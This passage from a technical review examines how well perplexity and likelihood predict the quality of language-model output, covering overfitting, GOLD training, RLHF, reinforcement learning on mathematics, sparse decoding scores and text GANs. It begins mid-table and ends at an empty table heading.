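| 2 layers | 40 | 1.38 | 3.92 | 2.49 |
| Recursive | 40 | 1.28 | 3.53 | 2.85 |
| 20 layers | 20 | 1.15 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| 20 layers | 40 | 1.45 | 4.22 | 3.01 |

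The first three rows show each model at its lowest validation loss (for the recursive model, one of the three runs reached that point after 28 passes). There, loss and judged quality rank the models identically. In the last row, the 20-layer model has overfitted, and its loss is the worst in the table, but its programs are judged second best. Across the first three rows, a difference of 0.1 nats goes with about 0.3 points from the judge. At that rate, the overfitted model's score should have fallen by about 0.8 points, but it fell by 0.11.

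The recursive model had a lower loss than the 20-layer model at first. The 20-layer model took the lead at pass 8, and the recursive model regained it at pass 40. The judge preferred the 20-layer model from pass 8 onwards, including after pass 40, when its loss was higher.

Sirivella and colleagues do not give a specific cause for the split. Growing overconfidence could explain it, as it could for the fine-tuned models whose answers improved while their loss rose. The evidence is limited because the programs scored only about 3 out of 10 and the examples had no unit tests to check the judge against.

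Other projects found a similar delay when they trained repeatedly on the same data. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), an autoregressive model's validation loss began to rise after about 10,000 steps, but its accuracy on two common-sense benchmarks began to fall only after about 30,000. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, also typically lose ability long after their loss starts to rise. A rising validation loss is thus a poor measure of how much a model's output has deteriorated, even if the loss ranked the model correctly before it began to rise.

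### Pretraining loss as a predictor

Large models train on most of their pretraining text only once, so this kind of overfitting is less of a concern, and several groups report that pretraining loss predicts ability well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this the perplexity–capability correspondence. It holds that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture. They checked it on small transformers that differed in where they normalise their internal values. Accuracy on tasks such as easy science questions followed the same trend against loss for both designs. They also warn that the correspondence breaks when the pretraining data changes.

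Much of the support comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 6,000 checkpoints. These included transformers and Mamba models, which have a very different architecture. Models with the same loss on web text had nearly the same loss on benchmark questions, regardless of architecture, but changing the pretraining data changed the relationship between the two losses.

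However, the benchmark result here is the loss on the correct answer, so one teacher-forced score is predicting another. Mamba's loss on a set of hard science questions followed the curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* also used loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy, because models of the sizes it tested get almost no mathematics, trivia or programming questions right. These results are good evidence that better likelihood on one text goes with better likelihood on another, but they do not test whether a model can write the answer itself.

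Accuracy is less predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that performance improved smoothly as loss fell on only 18 (39%) of 46 tasks from an earlier project. On the others it was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or got worse over part or all of the range. The text used to measure perplexity mattered too. On a conversational question-answering test, models pretrained on one web corpus looked better than models pretrained on another when perplexity was measured on web text, but the order reversed when it was measured on program code.

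Some of this irregularity comes from comparing models with similar losses and from noise in the scores. One yes-or-no task showed no trend among models with similar losses but a clearer one among models with more varied losses. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, measured the noise by testing successive checkpoints of models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. Over the last fifth of the largest model's training, its multiple-choice score averaged 50.7% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Larger models' scores did not fluctuate consistently less, and translation was the only one of nine kinds of task without visible fluctuations. Swings of that size can easily hide the effect of a small improvement in loss, so a single benchmark run can't show whether the model with the better likelihood is the better of two close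 models.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for the results in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026). They pretrained models that differed only in weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, then fine-tuned each model on reasoning tasks and scored the solutions it wrote. Lower pretraining loss usually went with better solutions, but there were clear exceptions. Among one-billion-parameter models trained for an unusually long time, the standard setting gave a loss of 2.609, and two stronger settings gave 2.621 and 2.706. Both models with stronger weight decay did noticeably better after fine-tuning, even though the one with the highest loss had a perplexity about 10% above that of the standard model.

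These models shared an architecture, a corpus and an objective, so the loss should have ranked them well. But they were fine-tuned between the two measurements, and a model's loss on web text does not measure how readily it learns from further training. The finding doesn't contradict the correspondence for models tested straight after pretraining, though most deployed models are trained further. Each group contained at most ten models, none with more than four billion parameters. Han and colleagues caution that for much larger models, or models trained for much longer, a markedly lower loss may outweigh the benefit of adapting more easily.

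## Models trained to be precise, and what likelihood says of them

Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and people give each half the time. Two hypothetical models answer it as follows.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers A | 99.9% | 25% |
| Answers B | 0.1% | 25% |
| Answers wrongly | never | 50% |
| Perplexity on people's answers | 31.6 | 4 |
| Forward KL | 2.76 | 0.69 |
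| Reverse KL | 0.69 | infinite |
| Total variation distance | 0.499 | 0.5 |

Model 1 never gives a wrong answer, but its perplexity is nearly eight times that of Model 2. Half of the test answers are B, and Model 1's loss on each of those is 6.9 nats. Model 2's loss is 1.4 nats on every answer, with no further penalty for its mistakes because the test set contains no wrong answers. Reverse KL ranks Model 1 ahead of Model 2, and total variation distance is nearly the same for both.

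Model 1 scores poorly because it almost excludes B. A preference for A would hurt its score much less. If it produced B 6.7% of the time, its perplexity would also be 4. Several training methods push models towards precision in this way, and one of them starts from ordinary maximum likelihood.

### Maximum likelihood weighted towards easy tokens

Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, adopted Huszár's criterion that a model's output is good if a person would probably have written it. Their ideal objective is the average of log P over the model's own output, without the entropy term that Huszár had added to preserve variety.

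Nobody can compute P, so they needed a substitute. The usual approach is to let the model write texts and reward the good ones, but most of its early attempts get no reward, so it learns nothing from them. Their method, GOLD (generation by off-policy learning from demonstrations), trains only on human-written texts. It uses importance weighting from reinforcement learning, which corrects for learning from someone else's behaviour by weighting each example by the ratio of the probability the learner gives it to the probability the other party gives it.

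The exact weight for a token is a product of such ratios over the whole text up to that token. Pang and He found that this made training slow and sensitive to its settings, so they kept only the ratio for the current token. They also treated the human writer's probability as a constant. The two gradients are then

- maximum likelihood: the sum over reference tokens of ∇ log p;
- GOLD: the sum over reference tokens of p × Q × ∇ log p.

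Here p is the probability the model gives the token, and Q is the reward collected from that token onwards. A token the model already favours therefore counts for more. The next table shows how strongly each method pushes up the token's score, which the model converts into a probability, when Q is 1.

| Model's probability for the token | Maximum likelihood | GOLD | GOLD, weight at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
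| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Maximum likelihood training corrects the model most strongly on the tokens to which it assigns the lowest probability. GOLD gives these tokens almost no weight unless the weight has a floor, which Pang and He set at 0.1 to 0.2 in their larger models.

Since p × ∇ log p equals ∇p, GOLD with a constant Q raises the sum of the probabilities of the reference tokens, whereas maximum likelihood raises the sum of their logarithms. Moving a token from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 0.001 to the sum of probabilities and 0.69 to the sum of logarithms. On the two-answer question, the average probability of people's answers is 0.5 for Model 1 and 0.25 for Model 2, so GOLD's objective is higher for Model 1. The objective is also the same however a model that is never wrong divides its answers between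 A and B. If 51% of people said A, the best model under this objective would always say A, and its perplexity would be infinite. A weight floor of 0.1 would prevent that, and the model would say B just under 10% of the time.

Pang and He tried three rewards:

- GOLD-δ gives every human reference the same reward of 1.
- GOLD-p rewards each token with its log-probability under a model already trained by maximum likelihood. One improbable word then spoils the whole sequence.
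- GOLD-s uses the probability itself, so a sequence with one odd word still earns credit for the rest.

GOLD-p and GOLD-s use a maximum-likelihood model as a stand-in for human judgement, which is safe only because they apply it to human text. When Stahlberg and Byrne instead searched freely for the translations that such a model scored as most probable, they often got empty ones.

The training then runs as follows.

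1. Train a model by maximum likelihood, and make a second copy of it to supply the weights.
2. For each reference token in a batch, take the copy's probability as the weight, or the floor if that is higher.
3. Add up the rewards of this token and the next five, and subtract a constant to reduce noise.
4. Update the model with the weighted gradient.
5. Refresh the copy at intervals, every 1,500 steps for most of the smaller models.

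The model never reads a word of its own writing at any point in this procedure.

### Better text and worse perplexity

Pang and He tested GOLD on writing questions about a passage, summarising news and translating German into English. The table compares maximum likelihood with GOLD-s. The quality scores are BLEU for questions and translation, and ROUGE-2 for summaries. ROUGE-2 measures how many word pairs a summary shares with a human-written one.

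| Task and model | Quality, maximum likelihood | Quality, GOLD-s | Perplexity, maximum likelihood | Perplexity, GOLD-s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, recurrent network | 14.23 | 16.10 | 29.25 | 158.45 |
| News summaries, recurrent network | 17.10 | 17.81 | 20.11 | 29.80 |
| Questions, BART | 20.68 | 21.98 | 5.96 | 7.67 |
| News summaries, BART | 21.28 | 22.09 | 5.41 | 9.60 |
| Short BBC summaries, BART | 22.08 | 22.58 | 5.07 | 6.85 |
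| Translation, transformer | 34.64 | 35.45 | 5.31 | 6.90 |

Quality improved and perplexity got worse in all six rows. Some of the quality gains are small, and the 95% interval for the BBC summaries, 22.25 to 22.92, only just excludes the baseline. The rise in perplexity is also a poor guide to the gain in quality. On news summaries with the recurrent network, GOLD-δ raised perplexity to 133 and improved ROUGE-2 by only 0.06, while GOLD-s raised perplexity to 30 and improved ROUGE-2 by 0.71.

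Human judges agreed with the automatic scores. Crowdworkers compared 200 pairs of outputs from the BART models for each task. For questions, they preferred GOLD's version in 38.0% of pairs and the maximum-likelihood version in 28.5%, and called the rest ties. With ties excluded, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The preference for GOLD was clearer on the two summary tasks (37.5% against 24.5%, and 35.0% against 21.5%), although the workers saw only a reference summary, not the article. It was clearest for questions generated by the recurrent network, at 44.3% against 23.0%.

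GOLD's worse perplexity seems puzzling because BLEU and perplexity both compare the model with the same human references. Pang and He explained it with histograms of the loss on individual tokens. GOLD has many tokens with a loss near zero and a long tail with very large losses, while maximum likelihood has fewer of both. For example, a hypothetical model that gives every reference token a probability of 20% has a perplexity of 5. One that gives 90% to eight tokens in ten and 0.01% to the other two has a worse perplexity of 6.9, but greedy decoding from correct prefixes would reproduce the reference at those eight places. BLEU rises with the number of matches and doesn't depend on how improbable the two misses were.

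GOLD also makes a model less sensitive to the decoding rule. When Pang and He switched the recurrent question-generation model from greedy decoding to top-k sampling with k = 20, BLEU fell from 14.13 to 10.08 after maximum likelihood training but only from 16.06 to 15.38 after GOLD. Part of this reduced sensitivity comes from a sharper output distribution, which a low temperature would also produce. But temperature never changes which token is most likely, so GOLD's gain of nearly two points under greedy decoding must come from changing which tokens the model ranks first.

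### Does GOLD reduce exposure bias?

Pang and He had workers rate 736 questions from the recurrent models on a scale from 1 to 4. Ratings of the maximum-likelihood model's questions dropped when the questions were longer than 14 words, while ratings of GOLD's stayed fairly level. One of the long failures was "what was the name of the project that was not digitize to digitize?" With correct prefixes, the maximum-likelihood model's loss hardly changed with position, so Pang and He attribute the drop to the model's own prefixes.

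The comparison is suggestive, but the experimenters did not control the length of the generated questions. A model that goes wrong may write a long question as a result, and long questions would then get poor ratings even if errors did not build up. Their explanation for GOLD's advantage is also doubtful. They write that GOLD trains on the prefixes that the model would produce, but their approximation of the weights abandons this, as they acknowledge, and all the prefixes in training are human. If GOLD copes better with its own prefixes, the more likely reason is that it makes fewer mistakes to begin with, or that it generalises better, as Schmidt would expect.

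Training on the model's own output added little in their experiments. They had the maximum-likelihood model write questions and rewarded it for BLEU, which raised its BLEU score from 14.23 to 14.55. The same training raised GOLD's score from 16.10 to 16.38. They had to mix in ordinary likelihood training to keep the process stable, which limited how far the model could move from its starting point.

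### What GOLD gives up

Pang and He discuss GOLD's possible loss of diversity under three meanings of the word. The first is the ability to give several good outputs for one input. They concede that GOLD may lack this ability and that the lack would matter in creative writing, but argue that one good output is usually enough for a summary or a translation. In open-ended conversation, GOLD might also settle on one common reply, the same weakness that led Meena's developers to score specificity as well as sense.

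The second meaning is how rich the language is. On the BBC articles, summaries from GOLD contained about 1% fewer distinct word sequences than those from maximum likelihood, and both contained about a fifth fewer than human-written summaries. GOLD's summaries copied slightly less from the articles. These counts pool one summary from each of thousands of articles, so they would be the same even if the model could write only one summary of each article.

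The third meaning is coverage of everything people write, and perplexity measures the loss of that coverage. Pang and He note that the references GOLD neglects are sometimes noise or outliers. They also conjecture that a maximum-likelihood model's coverage is worth less than it appears, because the model can produce many different samples but few of them are good.

### Perplexity after post-training

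GOLD is a small-scale method, but training large language models to be assistants has a similar effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured the perplexity of Llama 2 and OLMo models before and after such training. It used nine collections of text, including web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, news published after the models were built, instructions and chat.

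The RLHF models had higher perplexity than the pretrained models they came from on every collection, even the chat data, which resembles their usual output. Li and colleagues then trained every model further on each collection. The RLHF models still did worse, so the gap isn't just due to unfamiliar formatting, which a little more training would correct.

On text they generated themselves, RLHF models give their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9. For the pretrained models, the average is well below 0.7 on both human text and their own. But on human text, the RLHF models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the pretrained ones do. Their predictions are extremely concentrated only when they continue their own text, which a teacher-forced score on human text doesn't measure.

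Li and colleagues tested whether the higher perplexity was purely miscalibration, which a temperature setting would correct. They had models guess the last word of a story passage and counted how many wrong words a model ranked above the right one, a count that temperature cannot change.

| Llama 2 model | Right at the first guess | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, pretrained | 68.4% | 7.6 |
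| 7B, RLHF | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| 70B, pretrained | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| 70B, RLHF | 66.5% | 8.6 |

The ranking of words also got worse, though the larger model lost only about one point of accuracy. Its extra wrong guesses must come mostly from passages it already predicted poorly, which form the same long tail that appears in GOLD's histograms.

The concentration is visible in the RLHF models' answers, which repeat certain passages in the same order and differ in the text between them. Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. For the RLHF models, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60% of the answers to a prompt on average. The pretrained models' answers had far less text in common, even after the researchers adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model used about the same proportion of distinct phrases.

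Li and colleagues call these passages anchor spans and suggest that they serve as an outline. They argue that a model has to make its own future text predictable to write something long and coherent, but has to match the unpredictability of human text to model it well, so a model of fixed size can't avoid some trade-off between the two. The measurements are good evidence that the trade-off existed in the models of 2024, but weaker evidence that it is unavoidable, because a model that had merely learned one stock answer to each question would also produce anchor spans.

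*BehaviorBox* (2025) also found higher perplexity after RLHF on a mixture of web pages, books, code and academic papers. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on the next thing a person says in a conversation. The instruction-tuned models gave very low perplexity to their own sentences and much higher perplexity to the human ones, while the pretrained models gave nearly equal perplexity to both. Braverman and colleagues had found a clear mismatch in pretrained models, but they used older models and measured over 700 words of generated text rather than a single turn of conversation.

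The largest study concerns what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts from 208,021 participants with nearly 26 million responses, and measured the NLL that models give to each response. Post-trained models did worse than their pretrained versions in almost every comparison. The differences are modest. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, it grew with each generation even though the pretrained models kept improving:

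| Generation | Effect of instruction tuning (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Greater determinism can't fully explain why post-trained models have worse likelihood on people's responses. If it did, their likeliest response would match people's choices as often as before post-training, and Binz and colleagues found that it did not. The worse likelihood is a real failure here because the purpose is to predict people, including their mistakes. Further training doesn't have to make likelihood worse. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on transcripts from an earlier part of the dataset, predicted responses in unseen experiments 0.28 standard deviations better than before fine-tuning.

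Post-trained models, on the other hand, can be far better assistants than their pretrained versions. On *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which asks for literary and linguistic analysis, human graders gave DeepSeek V3 40.5% and its pretrained version 2.7%. Prompts and output limits differed, so training may not explain the whole gap. Yang and colleagues found almost no gap on multiple-choice questions when they decoded a pretrained 70B model with a low temperature and trimming. None of these projects measured likelihood and answer quality on the same pairs of models. Together, though, they suggest that a ranking by perplexity on human text would place most assistants below the pretrained models they came from.

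### The cost of leaving things out

The reason lies in the direction of the KL divergence. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoDMD*, a paper on speeding up video generators, give an exact result. Suppose the real distribution P is a mixture of parts that never overlap, such as texts in different languages, and part j has weight w. Suppose also that the model reproduces part j perfectly and never writes anything else. Every text x that the model writes has a real probability P(x) = w × Q(x), so log(Q(x)/P(x)) = −log w. This is the same for every output, so

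reverse KL = −log w.

The result doesn't depend on how many other parts there are or how important they are. A model that generates only one of two equally common kinds of text has a reverse KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is why Model 1 and the narrow bell curve in the earlier example both came out at 0.69.

The same model's test NLL has no upper limit. If the model assigns a total probability of ε to the missing parts, each text from them has an NLL of at least −log ε, which goes to infinity as ε goes to zero.

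A model that can write only 1% of what people write, but writes it perfectly, has a reverse KL of 4.61 nats per sequence. That is also the most by which the noise mixture's test NLL can exceed the good model's. Forward KL penalizes a model only lightly for adding garbage, as reverse KL does for omitting nearly everything people write.

When the model fits its chosen part imperfectly, the reverse KL is −log w, where w is the part's weight, plus the reverse KL within that part. The part with the largest weight therefore doesn't always give the lowest total. If a model can fit a part with weight 0.7 only to within 1 nat and a part with weight 0.3 to within 0.1 nats, the totals are 1.36 and 1.30 nats, so it does slightly better by generating only the rarer part.

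The result assumes a model that can represent only one part of the distribution. A large language model can represent many parts, and then reverse KL does not require it to drop any. Suppose Model 2 from the opening example is the reference model for reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a penalty weight β of 0.1. At the optimum, the probabilities of A and B both grow by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000, relative to those of the wrong answers, so the trained model gives each right answer practically 50%. Its perplexity is 2, the lowest possible. Perfect reinforcement learning with a fair reward would therefore improve the likelihood.

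The outcome changes if the reward depends on more than correctness. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1 because of its style, but gives B only 0.5. The optimum then favours A by a factor of exp(5), or 148. B's share falls to 0.7%, and the perplexity rises to 12, three times that of the reference model, although the trained model is almost never wrong. A modest stylistic preference in the reward can thus produce most of the rise in perplexity that Li and colleagues observed, even if the optimisation works perfectly.

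The theory has also misled people about what reinforcement learning preserves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes an experiment in which reinforcement learning learned new tasks at least as well as supervised fine-tuning and forgot substantially less. Lambert notes that one might expect the opposite, because fine-tuning minimises the forward KL, which is mass-covering. He explains that fine-tuning covers only the new examples and pulls probability away from everything else, while reinforcement learning moves the model's nearest existing behaviour towards the reward and leaves the rest mostly in place.

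### Correct solutions that become less probable

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained three small models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Before training, they had the starting model write four solutions to each problem. The probability of these solutions, including the correct ones, fell steadily during training. Meanwhile, the model's new solutions came increasingly from the region to which the starting model had already assigned the highest probability.

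The effect on accuracy depends on how many attempts the model gets. These figures are for Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems. A problem counts as solved within 256 attempts if at least one is correct.

| Model | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 256 attempts, before | 256 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 16.8% | 24.0% | 70.7% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 11.6% | 29.4% | 66.9% | 60.7% |
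| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 8.3% | 15.8% | 49.3% | 50.7% |

Across four benchmarks and three models, accuracy on one attempt rose in all twelve cases, while the share of problems solved within many attempts fell in ten. One-attempt accuracy depends on how reliably a model solves problems, while the many-attempt share depends mostly on how many it can solve at all. For example, a model that solves every problem 5% of the time gets 5% on one attempt and almost 100% within 256, while a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others gets 60% on both. The average NLL of correct solutions would be lower for the first model, since the second gives some of them a probability of zero.

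Nguyen and colleagues trace the effect to the same factor that appears in GOLD. In reinforcement learning on the model's own samples, an answer influences training in proportion to its probability, because the model must first produce it. If a problem has two correct solutions, the more probable one gets more reinforcement, and the gap between them grows. If all the sampled solutions to a problem are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem, and what it learns from easier problems can make it less likely to solve this one.

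The Qwen models show the drawback of this training. They started with two ways of solving problems, writing code and reasoning in words. Reasoning in words was more accurate on the training problems, so the models gradually stopped writing code during training. On Minerva, though, writing code had been more accurate.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does not prevent this, because it is a reverse KL, which adds almost nothing for solutions the model stops producing. Nguyen and colleagues replaced it with a forward KL and trained only on problems the model got wrong under greedy decoding. The 7B model then solved 30.4% of the Minerva problems in one attempt and 71.7% within 256 attempts, both better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. They changed the penalty and the choice of problems together, so the results table does not show how much each contributed.

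Likelihood was a good measure of the part of performance that had deteriorated. Nguyen and colleagues took pairs of checkpoints from the same training run and measured how much the later one had lowered the probability of the earlier one's correct solutions. On the test benchmarks, larger drops in this probability correlated strongly with larger drops in the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. However, accuracy on the first attempt rose as the likelihood fell.

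## Whether the penalty on precise models is unfair

Whether likelihood is unfair to a precise model depends on how much the user values variety. Zhang and colleagues, who measured the likelihood trap, write the aim of a text generator as

goal = average quality of the outputs + λ × entropy of the outputs,

where λ depends on the task. For translation and summarising, λ is close to zero. For conversation, where stock replies soon become useless, it is large.

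Quality can be measured as the share of right answers. On the question with two right answers, Model 1 then has a quality of 1 and an entropy of 0.008 nats. Model 2 has a quality of 0.5 and, if its wrong answers are all the same, an entropy of 1.04 nats. The formula therefore ranks Model 1 higher if λ is below about 0.48, whereas perplexity ranks Model 2 higher whatever the task. But entropy is a crude measure of variety because it also counts the variety that wrong answers add. If λ is above 1.44, the formula ranks Model 2 above even an ideal model that is always right and splits its answers evenly between A and B.

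Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) give the intuitive case for a small λ in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*. A single bad output can leave a user with a lasting poor impression, but nobody may notice that the model can't produce a certain sentence, especially if it can produce the same sentence with one word changed.

### Scoring models as people decode them

A second complaint is that the usual comparison is uneven. Published perplexity leaves out the decoding rule, because trimming unlikely tokens would make it infinite. A method such as GOLD builds caution into the model's parameters, where it raises the published perplexity. A maximum-likelihood model gets its caution from the decoding rule, so its published perplexity is unaffected. Hashimoto and colleagues also object to leaving out the decoding rule, but for a different reason. Measuring variety on the full distribution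 and quality on beam-search output makes a system look both varied and good, when it is only one or the other under any single way of decoding.

In *Sparse Text Generation*, Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020) proposed three scores that stay finite when some tokens have zero probability. All three still use teacher forcing.

- ε-perplexity adds a small constant ε to every token's probability and rescales. The real token's probability p becomes (p + ε)/(1 + ε|V|), where |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and the rest of the calculation is ordinary perplexity. The scorer picks the ε that gives the lowest result.
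- The sparsemax score is p + ½ Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where p is the real token's probability and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is 1 if the model is certain of the right token and 0 if it is certain of a wrong one.
- The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the model's prediction with a distribution that puts everything on the real token.

Suppose a decoding rule gives zero probability to a fraction f of the test tokens, and the others have probabilities far above ε. The best ε then spreads a total probability of f evenly over the vocabulary, so each missed token has a loss of ln(|V|/f) nats. With f = 5% and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 13.8 nats per missed token, and perplexity roughly doubles. Greedy decoding picked the right token 48.9% of the time on BookCorpus. For that accuracy, the calculation gives an ε-perplexity of about 505, and Martins and colleagues measured 507.

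They fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 model and got these results on WikiText-103. Repetition is how often the next token repeats a recent one.

| Decoding rule | ε-perplexity | Sparsemax score | Jensen–Shannon | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 13.29 | 0.683 | 0.375 | 0.349 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 15.51 | 0.686 | 0.370 | 0.357 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 21.90 | 0.683 | 0.364 | 0.373 |
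| Greedy choice | 512.50 | 0.499 | 0.355 | 0.450 |
| Entmax | 13.23 | 0.694 | 0.373 | 0.346 |

When perplexity includes the decoding rule, the ordinary model's perplexity is 17% higher under nucleus sampling and 65% higher under top-k. GOLD raised the perplexity of its four transformer models by 29% to 77%. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of GOLD's apparent disadvantage would disappear if the ordinary model's perplexity also included the decoding rule.

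None of the three scores is a satisfactory replacement for perplexity. As Martins and colleagues acknowledge, ε-perplexity evaluates a smoothed distribution that nobody samples from. Greedy decoding scores best on Jensen–Shannon divergence, even though it produces the most repetition. The sparsemax score equals 1 minus half the squared distance between the prediction and the right answer, so a model that guesses uniformly over the whole vocabulary gets about 0.5, slightly more than GPT-2 under greedy decoding.

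The last row of the table weakens the complaint of unfairness. Entmax replaces the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, and it can assign a token a probability of exactly zero. Because Martins and colleagues also trained the model with a matching loss, it learned which tokens to exclude. It kept about 2,500 of 50,257 tokens at an average step, yet its ε-perplexity was as good as the full distribution's. Crowdworkers rated its stories 3.6 out of 5 for engagement, against 3.2 for nucleus sampling. A model can rule out 95% of the vocabulary with almost no loss in smoothed likelihood, provided the excluded words are ones people rarely write in that context.

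Meister and colleagues tested how well such measures predict the quality of generated text. They applied five decoding rules, at many settings, to three small models and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with those of GPT-J, a much larger model. They measured quality with MAUVE, which scores how closely a set of generated texts resembles human-written ones.

| Measure against GPT-J | Rank correlation with MAUVE |
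|---|---|
| Reverse KL | −0.73 to −0.80 |
| Total variation distance | −0.73 to −0.77 |
| Smoothed NLL | −0.41 to −0.55 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | −0.11 to 0.08 |

A strongly negative correlation is good, since a smaller divergence should go with better text. Reverse cross-entropy is the average of −log P over the model's own predictions, so it rewards precision but not variety, and it did not predict text quality. Smoothed NLL did better, and the measures that count both precision and variety did best. The best text came from moderate trimming. GPT-J is also a maximum-likelihood model, so these figures show which measure agrees with a bigger model of the same kind, not with the true distribution.

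### Text GANs and the temperature sweep

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) for text were the most prominent attempt to replace maximum likelihood. The generator conditions on its own output during training, so exposure bias should not arise. From 2017 onwards, a series of papers reported that GANs produced better samples than maximum-likelihood models, but nearly all measured only sample quality.

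The standard test came from SeqGAN, an early text GAN. It used a small network with random parameters as the true distribution, so researchers could calculate the true probability of each generated sequence. A model that repeated one very probable sequence would score extremely well. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) showed this flaw in *Language GANs Falling Short* by lowering the temperature of an ordinary maximum-likelihood model.

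| Model | Average loss of its samples under the true distribution |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At temperature 1, the maximum-likelihood model scores worse than every GAN. At 0.4 it beats them all, and at 0.001 it has the best score in the table while generating almost the same sequence every time.

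Caccia and colleagues proposed comparing models by a temperature sweep, which means generating text from each model at many temperatures and plotting quality against diversity. Each model then has a curve instead of a point. If one model's curve is better everywhere, that model is preferable however much the user values diversity, and nobody has to choose λ.

On the artificial data, they measured diversity by the loss on held-out sequences. Maximum likelihood beat SeqGAN, LeakGAN and their own improved GAN at every level of diversity, and tied with CoT, a method whose objective is close to likelihood. They then used sentences from EMNLP2017 News, a standard collection of news text, with two pairs of measures:

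- BLEU-5 counts how many short word sequences in the samples also occur in real text. Self-BLEU-5 measures the same overlap among the model's own samples, so a high value means little variety.
- The language-model score is the loss that a separately trained model gives to the samples. For the reverse score, the experimenter trains a new model on the samples and measures its loss on real text.

Maximum likelihood again gave the better curve on both pairs. At a temperature of 0.8 it reached a BLEU-5 of 0.32 with a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.41, while LeakGAN, the best of the older GANs on BLEU-5, had 0.27 and 0.51. The GANs were also tuned more, with 300 training runs against about 50. The most successful GANs had long maximum-likelihood pretraining and very small learning rates, so adversarial training had changed them little. As soon as adversarial training began, the entropy of the output fell sharply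 and the test loss jumped. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) likewise reports that a conventional language model did at least as well as every GAN tested and that adversarial training consistently made results worse.

The penalty was fair for these GANs, because they lost variety and any quality they gained could have come from lowering the temperature. The same argument does not apply to GOLD, which improves under greedy decoding by an amount that no temperature setting can reproduce.

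The quality scores in the sweep are not very reliable, however. In *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) fitted a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. Its samples were very poor, but it had a BLEU-5 of 20.67 and a Self-BLEU-5 of 19.73, against 20.73 on both for the training data (on a scale of 100). They also point out that language-model scores may favour models trained by likelihood, because the scoring model was trained the same way. In addition, lowering the temperature token by token removes more variety from the start of a sentence than lowering it for whole sentences would. Caccia and colleagues tried two slower decoding methods with less of this bias and reached the same conclusion.

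The strongest GAN in this period was ScratchGAN, which de Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained without maximum-likelihood pretraining. Their main changes were very large batches, a reward for every token, and regularisation of the network that judges the samples. On the news sentences, its perplexity was 154, compared with 42 for the model trained by maximum likelihood, a gap of 1.3 nats per token. Yet it did slightly better on Fréchet embedding distance, which represents each sentence's meaning as a list of numbers and compares the distributions for real and generated sentences.

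As De Masson d'Autume and colleagues argue, perplexity favours the model trained to minimise it, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. They acknowledge that ScratchGAN needs better grammar as well as more variety to match the maximum-likelihood model's perplexity, and the language-model scores indicated that maximum-likelihood samples were more diverse. Fréchet distance is less sensitive to word order than BLEU, so it would miss some bad grammar.

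Many GANs output tokens without probabilities, so their likelihood can't be computed directly. *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models* (Tevet, Habib and colleagues, 2018) estimates it by sampling the next character 2,000 times after each real prefix and using the frequencies as probabilities. The tests used text8, which is Wikipedia text with 27 different characters, and measured bits per character, the NLL in base 2.

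| Model | Bits per character |
|---|---|
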